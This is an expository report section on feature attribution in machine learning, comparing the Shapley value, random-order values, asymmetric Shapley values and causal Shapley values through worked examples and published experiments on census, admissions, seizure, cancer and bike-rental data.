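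For this task, Il Idrissi and colleagues favour a proportional rule, which gives X₃ no credit in the first model. The rule's shares depend on the game, so the usual proof of consistency does not apply. Il Idrissi and colleagues also argue that the choice of v matters more than the choice of rule. Here X₃ can receive credit only because of the choice of v, as with the copied feature in the conditional game.

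With many features, listing every ordering is impossible, but we can estimate a random-order value by drawing orderings from the chosen probabilities and averaging the credits. *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* shows that such estimates are unbiased. It also describes how to reuse orderings drawn with probabilities p to estimate the attributions for other probabilities p′, by multiplying the credits from each ordering π by p′(π)/p(π) before averaging. An analyst who has sampled orderings to estimate Shapley values can therefore check how far the attributions would move under other probabilities without running the model again. The reweighted estimates become unreliable if p′ favours orderings that were very unlikely under p.

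In economics the Weber set has a different use. *Designing entry-monotone risk-sharing pools* (2026) describes it as a relaxation of the core, the set of payoffs that give every coalition S at least v(S) in total, so that no coalition can gain by leaving. The core can be empty, as in the "either" game, where each feature would need at least 1 but the total is only 1. The Weber set of that game runs from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Features cannot leave a model, so the core gives no obvious reason to prefer one explanation to another.

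### Conditions that bring back equal probabilities

A random-order value already satisfies efficiency, additivity and the null player condition, so by Shapley's theorem adding symmetry leaves only the Shapley value. In the flow diagram, pᵢ(S) then depends only on the number of features in S. With up to three features, all orderings must be equally likely. With four or more, the probabilities can differ without changing any attribution. For example, choosing uniformly among only the even orderings still gives the Shapley value.

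The uniqueness theorem needs less than full symmetry. Additivity extends the attributions in unanimity games to all other games, so we need to require equal shares only in unanimity games. In terms of orderings, this means that for every set, each member must be equally likely to come last among the members of that set. Checking pairs alone is not enough. If a sentence is read forwards or backwards with equal probability, each word in any pair is equally likely to come last, but in any set of three words the middle one never does.

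Checking only the full set would also miss some unequal rules. Suppose the orderings 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2 each have probability ⅓. Each feature comes last in one ordering, so each gets ⅓ of the three-way term. But feature 2 comes after feature 1 in two of the three orderings, so it gets ⅔ of the joint term of {1,2}.

If we add partnership, however, requiring an equal split of the unanimity game on the full set N is enough. By Kalai and Samet's theorem, only the weighted values then remain, including those with tiers, and the equal split forces equal weights in a single tier. Casajus's same-sign version of symmetry is also enough.

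We can also start from symmetry and add efficiency. Semivalues average each player's marginal contributions and treat all players alike, but the shares need not add up to the full coalition's value, as efficiency requires. The Banzhaf value is one example. Weber notes that the Shapley value is the only semivalue whose shares add up to 1 in every voting game that some coalition can win.

An analyst can instead put a condition on the probabilities themselves. Il Idrissi and colleagues point out that equal probabilities have the highest entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. An analyst could therefore choose the highest-entropy distribution that fits what is known about the order. If nothing is known, this rule gives the Shapley value. If the swab must come last, it gives probability ½ to each of the two remaining orderings.

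## Asymmetric Shapley values: orderings chosen by causal direction

To use a random-order value, an analyst has to choose the probabilities of the orderings. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, proposed basing them on the causal relations among the features. For example, if age influences education, age comes before education in every ordering with nonzero probability.

Their formula is the random-order value from the previous section. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper in 2020, suggested making it clearer that game theorists had already studied such rules extensively. Frye and colleagues added a source for the probabilities and a fixed choice of v, which is always the conditional version. The marginal version can produce impossible people, such as a husband who has never married, and they argue that an explanation cannot take causes into account unless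 it first reflects the correlations correctly.

### The case against equal shares

If two features have identical marginal contributions in the conditional game, Frye and colleagues infer that they carry the same information about the model's output. They think this usually happens because each feature determines the other. Symmetry then requires the two features to share the credit equally. If one is known to cause the other, the analyst may prefer to give all the credit to the cause, which also makes the explanation shorter.

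The copied feature from the start of this report is such a case. Its conditional game has v(∅) = ½ and a value of 1 for every other set, so the two features share ½. The Shapley value gives each feature ¼. If the original always becomes known before the copy, the original gets ½ and the copy gets 0.

This argument is about redundant features, but symmetry also applies to features that are not redundant. At a single input, two independent features can contribute equally because each adds something the other lacks, as in the two-feature game. Crediting only one of them would then leave out half of the explanation.

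### Causes first or effects first

Frye and colleagues describe two ways to choose the orderings. The *distal* approach favours root causes. It gives equal probability to all orderings in which every known cause comes before its effects, and probability 0 to the rest. A cause then gets credit for what it reveals while its effects are still unknown, and an effect gets credit only for what it adds to its causes. The *proximate* approach favours immediate causes by putting effects before their causes.

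Suppose that feature 1 causes feature 2. Both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, they are jointly normal, and their correlation is 0.5. The model outputs x₂ and never reads x₁, and we want to explain its prediction for the input (2, 2). Learning that x₁ = 2 raises the expected value of x₂ from 0 to 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the conditional game is

v(∅) = 0, v({1}) = 1, v({2}) = 2, v({1,2}) = 2.

When the cause comes first in the ordering, feature 1 gets 1 and feature 2 gets the remaining 1. When the effect comes first, feature 2 gets 2 and feature 1 gets 0. The table also includes the model x₁ + x₂, for which v({1}) = v({2}) = 3 and v({1,2}) = 4.

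| Value function and orderings | Model x₂ | Model x₁ + x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional, cause first | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Conditional, effect first | (0, 2) | (1, 3) |
| Conditional, equal weights | (0.5, 1.5) | (2, 2) |
| Marginal, any ordering | (0, 2) | (2, 2) |

In the model x₁ + x₂, the features contribute equally at this input, although neither determines the other. The cause-first rule gives them 3 and 1, so it violates symmetry here too.

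For any linear model β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ with correlation γ between the standardized features, the cause-first attributions are x₁(β₁ + γβ₂) and β₂(x₂ − γx₁). Van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) give this formula in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* and point out that the cause's attribution equals its total effect in a standard mediation analysis, which is its direct effect plus the effect that passes through feature 2.

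The last row of the table is the same for every ordering because the features of a linear model do not interact in the marginal game. The ordering probabilities therefore matter here only because one feature can serve as a proxy for another under the conditional v.

Van de Wiel and colleagues write more generally that marginal values are the same with or without the asymmetry. This is true of additive models like theirs, but not of models with interactions. For the model x₁x₂ at the same input, the marginal version gives v({1}) = v({2}) = 0 and v({1,2}) = 4, so whichever feature comes last in the ordering gets all 4.

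### Using partial causal knowledge

The distal approach needs only the causal relations the analyst knows, not a complete causal graph. The analyst discards every ordering that breaks one of these relations and divides the probability equally among the rest. With no known relations, the result is the ordinary Shapley value. If the relations fix the position of every feature, only one ordering remains and the result is a fixed-order rule.

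Ulrich Faigle and Walter Kern had studied this average in 1992, in *The Shapley Value for Cooperative Games Under Precedence Constraints*. In their games, a player can join a coalition only after certain other players. In place of symmetry, they required the members of a unanimity game to share its value in proportion to how often each comes last in the permitted orderings.

Suppose that feature 1 causes feature 2, and that we know nothing about feature 3. The permitted orderings are 1-2-3, 1-3-2 and 3-1-2, with probability ⅓ each. In each unanimity game, the credit again goes to the last member:

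| Unanimity game | Attributions |
|---|---|
| {1,2} | (0, 1, 0) |
| {1,3} | (⅓, 0, ⅔) |
| {2,3} | (0, ⅔, ⅓) |
| {1,2,3} | (0, ⅔, ⅓) |

No weighted Shapley value gives these attributions. Features 1 and 3 both get part of their joint term, so they would have to be in the same tier. The same is true of features 2 and 3. Features 1 and 2 would then also share a tier, so feature 1 could not get 0 in the game on {1,2}.

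The table also shows a side effect of the equal probabilities. Feature 3 gets twice as much as feature 1 of their joint term, even though we know nothing about how the two are related. The constraint pushes feature 1 towards the front, so feature 3 usually comes after it.

The imbalance grows with the number of known effects. If feature 1 has k effects, with no known order among them, feature 3 is equally likely to take any of the k + 2 positions, and it comes before feature 1 only if it takes the first. Feature 1's share of the joint term is therefore 1/(k + 2), which is ⅓ for one effect and 1/10 for eight. This is true even if the effects are null features, meaning they never change v. Adding null features does not change the other features' ordinary Shapley values, but here it moves credit between features 1 and 3.

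Frye and colleagues' general definition allows other probabilities. Giving probability ½ to each of the orderings 1-2-3 and 3-1-2 also respects the causal relation, and it evenly splits feature 3's joint terms with features 1 and 2.

### The claim of uniqueness

Frye and colleagues state that asymmetric Shapley values "uniquely satisfy" efficiency, linearity and the null player condition. They clearly mean that only this family of values satisfies the three conditions, not that a single rule does. Even this claim is false, because Weber's theorem also requires positivity (his monotonicity condition), which they don't list.

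Their three conditions therefore allow the negative weights on orderings described in the previous section. In the chain example with the model x₂, a weight of 2 on "effect first" and −1 on "cause first" gives (−1, 3). Feature 1 gets a negative attribution although it never lowers the output in this game, and no average over orderings can produce that.

This error resembles Lundberg and Lee's, since both papers omit a condition that the borrowed theorem needs. It does less harm here because every asymmetric Shapley value satisfies the missing condition, positivity, and we can add it to the list without changing the method. Adding SHAP's consistency instead would work equally well.

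Asymmetric Shapley values satisfy consistency because their ordering probabilities come from causal relations in the data, which stay the same when, for example, a bank replaces its loan model. Consistency is no longer guaranteed if an analyst revises the causal graph at the same time as the model.

Frye and colleagues also write that symmetry holds only if all orderings are equally likely. Like the similar claim by Il Idrissi and colleagues, this claim is true for up to three features but not for four or more.

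### Income and sex in census data

In their main experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They put age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features, which include education, marital status, relationship and occupation. They left the order within each group free, so one in 495 of all orderings meets this requirement.

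The attributions, averaged over the dataset, add up to the model's accuracy minus a baseline. Accuracy here means the chance of a correct answer when we draw each answer from the model's predicted probabilities. About 76% of people are in the larger income class, so guessing in proportion to the class sizes is already right about 64% of the time (0.76² + 0.24²). The averaged attributions therefore add up to much less than the full accuracy.

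Frye and colleagues compared three sets of attributions:

- With the marginal v and equal weights, marital status got more credit than relationship, which suggests that the network relies on it more directly.
- With the conditional v and equal weights, the two got the same credit, because they are so closely correlated.
- With the conditional v and the causal orderings, sex got the largest attribution of all, about 3% of the accuracy. Its ordinary Shapley value was fairly small.

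Changing v and the orderings in separate steps lets us distinguish their effects. Sex gained credit because it helps to predict marital status, relationship, occupation and working hours. But some of this credit may not reflect a causal effect, because the relationship feature has values such as "husband", which reveal a person's sex by definition.

When a model has interactions, features placed first in the ordering can get less than their Shapley values. Frye and colleagues write that such features get at least their Shapley values, and strictly more only if they help to predict later features that the model uses. Suppose, however, that a model predicts whether two independent coins land differently. Knowing how one coin landed leaves the accuracy at 0.5, and knowing both raises it to 1. Each coin's Shapley value is 0.25, but the coin placed first gets 0.

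### Testing for unfair discrimination

Frye and colleagues use effect-first orderings to test for *unresolved discrimination*, a concept from earlier work on causal fairness. It occurs when a sensitive attribute such as gender influences a decision other than through resolving variables, which are features the analyst has declared acceptable. In college admissions, the applicant's choice of department could be a resolving variable. The test puts the resolving variables before the sensitive attributes, so gender gets credit only for what it adds once the department is known.

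They created two sets of admissions data, each recording gender, test score and department. In the fair set, the college admitted 62% of men and 38% of women, but only because women applied more often to the more competitive department. In the unfair set, the figures were 64% and 36%, and men also benefited from referrals by other men, which the data did not record.

A neural network trained on each set reached about 73% accuracy. Gender's asymmetric attribution was about 0 for the fair set and clearly above 0 for the unfair one. The ordinary Shapley value with the conditional v could not distinguish the two cases, because gender helps predict the choice of department in both.

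The marginal v might also have separated them. A model that had learned the fair admission process exactly would ignore gender, so gender would get 0 in every ordering of the marginal game. The conditional v has an advantage when a model ignores gender but uses a proxy for it, such as a hobby, because gender then gets credit in the orderings where it comes before the hobby.

The test can also raise a false alarm. Suppose that half of all applicants have a high score, whatever their gender, and that people apply to the competitive department if they are women or have a high score. The model admits exactly those with a high score. Two-thirds of applicants to the competitive department have a high score, compared with half of the women there. If her score is unknown, learning that such an applicant is a woman lowers her expected chance of admission from ⅔ to ½. The score is unknown when gender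 is added in one of the three permitted orderings, so gender gets an attribution of −1/18, although admission depends only on the score.

In Frye and colleagues' data, the score does not influence the choice of department, so this problem does not arise. In the example, declaring the score a resolving variable removes the false alarm, because gender then comes last and gets 0.

### Time series and feature selection

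Measurements in a time series have a natural order, so the analyst can use that single ordering. Frye and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network to detect epileptic seizures from one-second recordings of brain activity, each with 178 time steps. They treated each time step as a feature and credited it with the accuracy gained by adding it to the earlier steps.

The asymmetric Shapley values fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps, while the ordinary Shapley values varied by less than a factor of 10 across the whole second. Frye and colleagues conclude that the later steps add little once the first 25 are known.

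Frye and colleagues explain that each recording is an arbitrary snapshot of continuous activity, so the early steps are not systematically more informative than any other part. If we reversed the ordering, we should expect the credit to concentrate on the late steps instead. The comparison also changes both the orderings and the value function, because they computed the ordinary values with the marginal v and the asymmetric ones with the conditional v.

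The NeurIPS reviewer would have preferred to see individual recordings, with their attributions compared to the regions where seizures occur. That comparison would not work well in these data, because seizures usually last 30 to 120 seconds and so fill either the whole recording or none of it.

The same experiment supports using asymmetric Shapley values for feature selection. If a set of features U comes before all the others, the attributions to features in U add up to v(U) − v(∅), averaged over the data. This is the accuracy that the model gains from U alone. With a flexible enough model and enough data, it should match the accuracy of a new model trained only on U. Frye and colleagues checked this by training a separate classifier on each initial stretch of the recording. The classifiers' accuracies closely followed the running total of the asymmetric attributions.

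An analyst who only wants to know how much is lost by dropping the other features does not need attributions, because v(U) is a single value of the game. Attributions are useful for comparing many nested sets, as with the 178 time steps.

The conditional v can fail to match retrained models if the models are less flexible. Van de Wiel and colleagues simulated an outcome that depends on the square of one feature and linearly on the others. When they refitted a model of the same form without the squared feature, that feature's effect did not transfer to the feature that causes it. The effect did transfer when they used the conditional v, which averages the original model's output.

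### Computing the values

Causal constraints can make the calculation easier. In *Beyond Shapley*, Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola (2026) consider data in which one feature influences all the others, which are independent of each other given that feature. Computing ordinary Shapley values with the conditional v is intractable for such data, even if the model depends on only one feature.

Cause-first orderings always put the common cause first, so its attribution is v({1}) − v(∅). The remaining features are independent given the common cause, so their attributions are the ordinary Shapley values for independent features. Efficient algorithms for computing these values already exist for decision trees.

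For other causal graphs, Companeetz and colleagues group the orderings by the set of features that come before the feature being credited, much as the subset form of the Shapley value does. If the graph is a tree with a single root, this set always contains the feature's ancestors and never its descendants, so the sets differ only in which unrelated features they contain. In a medical test network called Child, they found about 741 billion permitted orderings but only about 2,000 groups for the average feature. Their algorithm found all the groups in under a second.

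Van de Wiel and colleagues count subsets in a similar way. In the three-feature example, feature 2 follows {1} in one permitted ordering and {1,3} in two, so the weights on its two marginal contributions are ⅓ and ⅔. The weights differ between features, so Kernel SHAP's regression, which uses one set of weights for all features, does not apply.

If there are too many groups, we can sample orderings. But if we build each ordering by repeatedly choosing with equal probability among the features whose causes are already in place, some orderings will be too likely. In the three-feature example, features 1 and 3 would each come first half of the time, so 3-1-2 would have probability ½ instead of ⅓. Companeetz and colleagues correct this by choosing each feature in proportion to the number of permitted orderings that continue from it, so feature 1 comes first with probability ⅔. In the Child network,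 1,000 sampled orderings took about a second to draw and gave an average relative error of about 8%, with the largest relative errors on very small attributions.

They use the same network to describe both the correlations in the data and the causal relations. They warn that this is justified only if the arrows represent causes, since many networks can describe the same correlations.

Estimating the conditional v is another obstacle, because most Shapley software computes only the marginal version. The R package *shapr* (Jullum, Olsen and colleagues, 2025) specialises in the conditional version and can also compute asymmetric values when the user supplies causal information.

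### Genes and tumour stage

Van de Wiel and colleagues built on this package to study relapse in colorectal cancer. Researchers often judge how important genes are by removing them from a model and measuring the loss of accuracy. This can understate the genes' importance if they affect the outcome through disease stage, because stage remains in the model and carries much of the same information.

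Their data covered 845 patients, 253 of whom had a relapse or another event that ended the follow-up. They trained a random forest on 676 patients and tested it on the other 169. They measured its performance by the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that the model ranks in the right order, for which chance gives 0.5. The full model scored 0.754, and a model without the genes scored 0.731, a loss of only 0.023. The attributions divide the full model's 0.254 above chance:

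| Feature | Equal weights | Genes before stage |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | 0.130 | 0.173 |
| Tumour stage | 0.091 | 0.062 |
| Age | 0.021 | 0.010 |
| Gender | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Tumour site | 0.002 | 0.001 |

Even with equal weights, genes get much more credit than the loss of 0.023 suggests. Most of the correction therefore comes from averaging over sets of features, and the causal constraint adds less. Age loses half its credit although the constraint does not involve it directly, perhaps because the constraint tends to place the genes before it. With only 169 test patients, small differences in the table may be due to chance.

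The result also depends on how the researchers built the gene features. One feature is a prediction of the tumour stage from gene activity. The increase in its attribution, from 0.025 to 0.048, accounts for about half of the genes' total gain. Placing this prediction before the stage itself in every ordering is bound to shift some of the stage's attribution to it.

### Credit for features the model never reads

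The most common complaint about these values is that they can credit a feature the model ignores. In the chain example, the model outputs x₂, yet feature 1 gets half of the prediction. This is misleading for someone who wants to know what the model computes. The null player condition does not prevent this credit, because feature 1 is not null in the conditional game.

Frye and colleagues reply that they are answering a different question. Other researchers treat the model's calculation, from inputs to output, as the causal process and find ordinary Shapley values sufficient for explaining it. Asymmetric Shapley values are meant to include the causal structure of the data, in which x₁ does influence the output through x₂. Causality was also an issue during peer review. The NeurIPS meta-review of *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2020) mentions a "heated discussion" and says the rebuttal clarified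 a distinction about causality.

As with the unused feature X₃ in the previous section, the credit comes from the choice of v, and the ordering changes only its size. Drawing an arrow in the wrong direction would change the attributions from (1, 1) to (0, 2). Frye and colleagues advise users to include causal relations only after a domain expert has verified them.

### Features that are effects of the target

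In many prediction problems, the features are effects of the quantity being predicted, as symptoms are of a disease. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, test attribution methods on such a case. A patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. Both breakfast and diabetes raise the glucose level, but breakfast does not affect whether the patient has diabetes.

Ordinary Shapley values make a large breakfast look like evidence against diabetes, because it could also explain a high glucose reading. The cause-first rule avoids this by placing breakfast before glucose. Breakfast on its own does not change the probability of diabetes, so it gets 0 and glucose gets all the credit.

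Martin and Haufe nevertheless object that the rule treats causes and effects of the target inconsistently. If X influences M, which influences the target Y, then X comes first and gets credit for its information about Y. If the arrows are reversed, so that Y influences M, which influences X, then M comes first. X gets 0 because it adds no information beyond M, even though it may be as strongly correlated with Y as before. The effect-first rule has the opposite problem, giving X credit in the reversed chain and 0 in the original one.

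Whether this is a defect depends on what the attribution should measure. If it should measure how informative X is on its own, X should get credit in both chains. If it should trace the prediction back to the earliest features in the graph, there is more reason to credit M than X in the reversed chain, because M is a cause of X.

### Correlation from a common cause

Finally, the orderings record only the direction of an influence, not its strength. In the chain example, the correlation of 0.5 might come partly from x₁ influencing x₂ and partly from a hidden common cause of both. Feature 1 would still come first and get 1, although changing x₁ would move x₂ by less than that.

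Van de Wiel and colleagues therefore warn against reading asymmetric Shapley values as causal effects without further assumptions. They do not know whether hidden common causes link the genes to age, gender and tumour site, and they chose this method partly because it does not require them to know. Separating influence from correlation requires a different v that describes what happens when someone sets a feature to a given value.

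## Causal Shapley values: interventions in the value function, symmetry kept

In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) separate influence from correlation by defining v(S) as the model's expected output when someone sets the features in S to their values. They then take the ordinary Shapley value of this game, with equal weight on every ordering.

Causal and asymmetric Shapley values are easy to confuse because both require the user to say which features cause which. Asymmetric values use this knowledge to choose the orderings and give up symmetry. Causal values use it to calculate v, so they still satisfy symmetry and every other condition in Shapley's and Young's theorems. Heskes and colleagues call the two choices "orthogonal", and an analyst can combine them by using the causal v with unequal weights on the orderings.

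### Observing a value and setting it

In *Causal Machine Learning*, Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) use a lawn sprinkler to explain the difference between observing a variable and setting it. The sprinkler wets the pavement either way, but a farmer who finds that it has run for ten minutes also learns something about the season, and so about how much rain to expect. A farmer who decides to run it for ten minutes learns nothing about the season or the rain.

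The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(X = x) for setting a variable. In a causal graph, setting a variable removes the arrows that point to it, because its usual causes no longer determine its value. The causal value function is

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)],

where X_S stands for the features in S and x_S for their values in the input being explained. The conditional version has the same form without the "do".

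If we know the causal graph, we can calculate the effect of an intervention from ordinary probabilities. When feature 1 causes feature 2 and nothing else connects them, their joint distribution is P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁). Setting x₁ removes the first factor and leaves P(x₂ | x₁), the same distribution x₂ would have if we had observed that value of x₁. If we set x₂ instead, we remove the second factor, and x₁ keeps its usual distribution, P(x₁).

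### The chain example under interventions

In the chain example, the model outputs x₂, the input is (2, 2) and the correlation is 0.5. Only v({1}) depends on the causal graph; the other values are v(∅) = 0 and v({2}) = v({1,2}) = 2. If x₁ influences x₂, setting x₁ to 2 raises the expected value of x₂ to 1, so v({1}) = 1. If x₂ influences x₁, or a common cause explains the correlation, setting x₁ does not affect x₂ and v({1}) = 0.

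When features influence each other, as obesity and sleep apnoea do, Heskes and colleagues treat setting a feature the same as observing it, so v({1}) = 1. The table lists the attributions for all four explanations of the same data. In the "cause first" rows, both orders have equal probability if neither feature is known to come first.

| Value function and weights | 1 causes 2 | 2 causes 1 | Common cause | Mutual influence |
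|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, equal weights | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Conditional, equal weights | (0.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 1.5) |
| Conditional, cause first | (1, 1) | (0, 2) | (0.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 1.5) |
| Causal, equal weights | (0.5, 1.5) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (0.5, 1.5) |
| Causal, cause first | (1, 1) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (0.5, 1.5) |

With equal weights, neither the marginal nor the conditional version's answer changes from column to column, because neither version uses the causal graph. Changing the orderings helps when one feature causes the other, but when the two have a common cause, feature 1 still gets 0.5 even though changing it would not alter the prediction. The causal v corrects this with either choice of weights.

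The last two rows differ only in the first column, so the causal v does not determine how to divide credit between a cause and its effect. Heskes and colleagues say the answer may depend on context. They cite one theory that people judge causes by imagining events in several orders, which suits equal weights, and another that people mostly credit the root cause of a sequence of events, which suits the cause-first rule.

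### The causal information that the user supplies

Few analysts know the complete causal graph of their data, so Heskes and colleagues require only a list of feature groups in causal order and, for each group with more than one member, whether the correlations within it come from a common cause or from mutual influence. This information defines a *causal chain graph*, with arrows between groups and undirected links inside them.

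To calculate v(S), we go through the groups in order and draw values for the features that are not in S. In a group with a common cause, we draw them given the earlier groups only, because setting one member does not affect the others. In a group with mutual influence, we draw them given the earlier groups and the members that are already set. We then run the model on the completed input, repeat this many times and average the outputs.

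Suppose that season is the first group, and that temperature and humidity, which influence each other, form the second. Setting the season changes the distribution of both weather features. Setting the temperature changes the distribution of humidity but does not affect the season.

When all features are in a single group, the causal v is the marginal one if they have a common cause and the conditional one if they influence each other. An analyst who knows nothing about the causal order therefore still has to make a causal assumption to choose between the two.

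The two kinds of group cannot describe every case. Suppose raising x₁ by 1 raises x₂ by 0.2, and a hidden common cause accounts for the rest of their correlation of 0.5. Setting x₁ to 2 then raises x₂ by 0.4, so the causal Shapley values are (0.2, 1.8). A chain graph can only approximate this, either with an arrow from feature 1 to feature 2, which gives (0.5, 1.5), or with one group that has a common cause, which gives (0, 2).

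An analyst who knows the full causal model can use the correct v directly. But knowing only the graph may not be enough, because we cannot always determine the effect of an intervention from observational data. In this example, we cannot infer from the correlation alone that the effect is 0.2.

### Direct and indirect effects

Heskes and colleagues divide each marginal contribution into two parts. The *direct effect* is the change in the expected output when we give the model the actual value of feature i but leave the distribution of the unknown features as it was. The *indirect effect* is the further change when the unknown features respond to the intervention on i. In symbols, if the features in S are already set and R contains the unknown features other than i, then

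direct = E[f(x_S, xᵢ, X_R) | do(x_S)] − E[f(x_S, Xᵢ, X_R) | do(x_S)],

indirect = E[f(x_S, xᵢ, X_R) | do(x_S, xᵢ)] − E[f(x_S, xᵢ, X_R) | do(x_S)].

Adding the two lines cancels the middle term and leaves v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). Averaging each part over the orderings splits the attribution in the same way.

If feature 1 causes feature 2 and the model outputs x₂, feature 1 has only an indirect effect. This effect is 1 when feature 1 comes first in the ordering and 0 when it comes second, because x₂ is then already fixed, for an average of 0.5. Feature 2 has only a direct effect, which is 2 when feature 2 comes first and 1 when it comes second, for an average of 1.5.

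The marginal version has no indirect effects, because the unknown features don't change with the known ones. We can also split conditional Shapley values into direct and indirect effects, but the "indirect effect" includes correlations that aren't causal. When the features have a common cause, the conditional version still gives feature 1 an indirect effect of 0.5.

Heskes and colleagues describe a causal Shapley value as an estimate of a feature's total effect on the prediction. But in the example, setting x₁ to 2 has a total effect of 1, and feature 1 gets only half of it. The other half goes to feature 2 because of the ordering in which feature 2 comes first. With equal weights on the orderings, the attribution averages effects in different contexts, whereas the cause-first rule gives feature 1 its full total effect.

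### Symmetry in the game and symmetry in the model

Symmetry applies to features that contribute equally to v, which need not be features that the model uses in the same way. The model x₁ + x₂ treats its two inputs identically, and in the chain example they also have the same value, mean and standard deviation. If feature 1 causes feature 2, the causal game is nevertheless

v(∅) = 0, v({1}) = 3, v({2}) = 2, v({1,2}) = 4.

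Setting x₁ to 2 adds 2 directly and another 1 through x₂, while setting x₂ to 2 adds only 2, so the causal Shapley values are (2.5, 1.5). These unequal values do not violate symmetry, because the features contribute unequally to v. In the conditional game the features contribute equally, so each gets 2.

One kind of symmetry can hold without the other even when the features have no causal relation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, discuss the model x₁ + x₂ with independent features that each equal 1 or 2. The first is 2 with probability p and the second with probability q. For the input (2, 2), the attributions are 1 − p and 1 − q. If p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, feature 1 gets 0.1 and feature 2 gets 0.9.

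Sundararajan and Najmi, who devised the example, considered it a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues disagree. A value of 2 is normal for feature 1 and unusual for feature 2, so feature 2 explains more of the difference between this prediction and the average. v({1}) is therefore smaller than v({2}), although f is symmetric. I think Janzing and colleagues are right, given that the baseline is the average prediction. With a fixed baseline input of (1, 1), each feature would get 1.

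Two features can also be equal in the game even when the model treats them differently. Suppose, in the earlier example of a copied feature, the original x₁ causes the copy x₂ and the model outputs x₂. Setting either feature to 1 raises the expected output from ½ to 1, and then setting the other adds nothing. Each feature therefore gets ¼, although the model never uses x₁.

Frye and colleagues objected to symmetry because of cases like this, in which they would rather give the original the full ½. The causal v does so only if the model outputs x₁, because setting the copy then has no effect. When the model uses the copy, as it does here, an analyst who wants to credit only the original still needs unequal weights.

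### Intervening on the model's inputs

Janzing and colleagues also base v on interventions, but they reach a different value function. They distinguish a feature of the real world from the number the software receives. In a bank's loan model, for example, these are the customer's true income and the income entered in the form. The two normally agree, but someone could change the entry without changing the true income.

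Changing one entry has no effect on the others, whatever causes what in the world. The remaining inputs therefore keep their usual joint distribution:

E[output | do(inputs in S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_R)],

where X_R stands for the remaining inputs. This is the marginal v. The only causal knowledge it requires is that a model's inputs cause its output, which is true of every model.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional v and used the marginal v as an approximation that is easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal v is the right definition, and they warn against trying to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional version more accurately. Their main example is the copied feature, which the model ignores but which receives credit under the conditional version. They want the null player condition to hold for the model as well as the game, so that a feature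 the model doesn't use gets 0.

Heskes and colleagues accept the reasoning but consider interventions in the world, where earning more could also reduce a customer's debts, rather than on the model's inputs. They chose the name "causal" because other researchers were already using "interventional Shapley values" for the marginal version. Which version to use depends on the purpose of the explanation. An engineer who suspects that a model relies on the wrong column should use the marginal version, while a customer who wants to know how income affects the bank's decision, including through debt, needs the causal one.

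Like the marginal v, the causal v can run the model on combinations of features that never occur in the data. If we set the temperature to 13 degrees and leave the season unchanged, some of the completed inputs will describe a cold day in July. The training data may contain nothing similar, so the model's output for these inputs may mean little.

### Season and temperature in bike rentals

Heskes and colleagues tested causal Shapley values on daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C., from 2011 and 2012. They trained boosted decision trees on 80% of the days and explained the predictions for the rest. The features were the number of days since the start of 2011, two variables for the season, the temperature, the "feels like" temperature, wind speed and humidity.

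The day count comes first in the causal ordering, the two season variables second and the four weather variables third. The season variables are assumed to share a common cause, and the weather variables to influence one another. The ordering reflects the assumption that season affects weather, not the reverse.

The marginal version credited mostly temperature and gave season little. The causal version gave season much more of the credit for high rentals in summer and low rentals in winter. The researchers then compared two days in 2012 with similar temperatures and predictions:

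| | 10 October | 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature (°C) | 13 | 13.27 |
| Predicted rentals | 6,117 | 6,241 |
| Temperature for the time of year | Low | High |

The marginal version explained the two predictions in nearly the same way, mainly by temperature. The asymmetric version put most of the weight on season. The causal version with equal weights gave credit to both temperature and season, and its explanations for the two days differed. Heskes and colleagues prefer this result because people tend to explain an event by comparing it with what is normal, and 13 degrees is mild for December but cool for October.

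This comparison shows that the choice of method matters, but not that the causal explanation is correct. Because causal Shapley values average over all orderings, they will usually fall between an explanation based on direct effects and one based on root causes. Experiments with people are needed to test whether users find this compromise more helpful. Heskes and colleagues recommend such experiments but did not conduct them.

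They found smaller differences in data on Alzheimer's disease. There they used age, gender, education, a genetic risk factor and three biological markers to identify patients with dementia or mild cognitive impairment. The features were only weakly dependent, so marginal and causal values were similar. The asymmetric version again emphasised a root cause, the genetic risk factor, which affects one of the markers.

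### The effect of an arrow with no strength

Heskes and colleagues' main argument against relying on asymmetric weights is about arrows that represent little or no influence. Their example model outputs 1 if two binary features differ and 0 if they match, and they explain its output of 0 for the input (0, 0). The table shows the attributions before and after the analyst draws an arrow from feature 1 to feature 2. In the last row, the features match 60% of the time instead of 50%, because feature 1 weakly influences feature 2.

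| Causal graph and data | Causal v, equal weights | Causal v, cause first |
|---|---|---|
| No arrow, features agree 50% of the time | (−0.25, −0.25) | (−0.25, −0.25) |
| Arrow, features agree 50% of the time | (−0.25, −0.25) | (0, −0.5) |
| Arrow, features agree 60% of the time | (−0.25, −0.15) | (0, −0.4) |

In the second row, the arrow has zero strength, so the features are still independent. The arrow doesn't change the causal values with equal weights, but under the cause-first rule it moves all of feature 1's share to feature 2. The conditional v gives the same cause-first results. As the influence grows from zero, the equal-weight values change gradually. Heskes and colleagues observed the same cause-first jump when they trained 100 neural networks for each strength of influence, each on 100 data points.

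This is a good reason not to impose an ordering based on a link that might not exist. The objection is weaker when the link is strong and well established, and Heskes and colleagues allow that asymmetric causal values may be preferable when there is a clear order in time.

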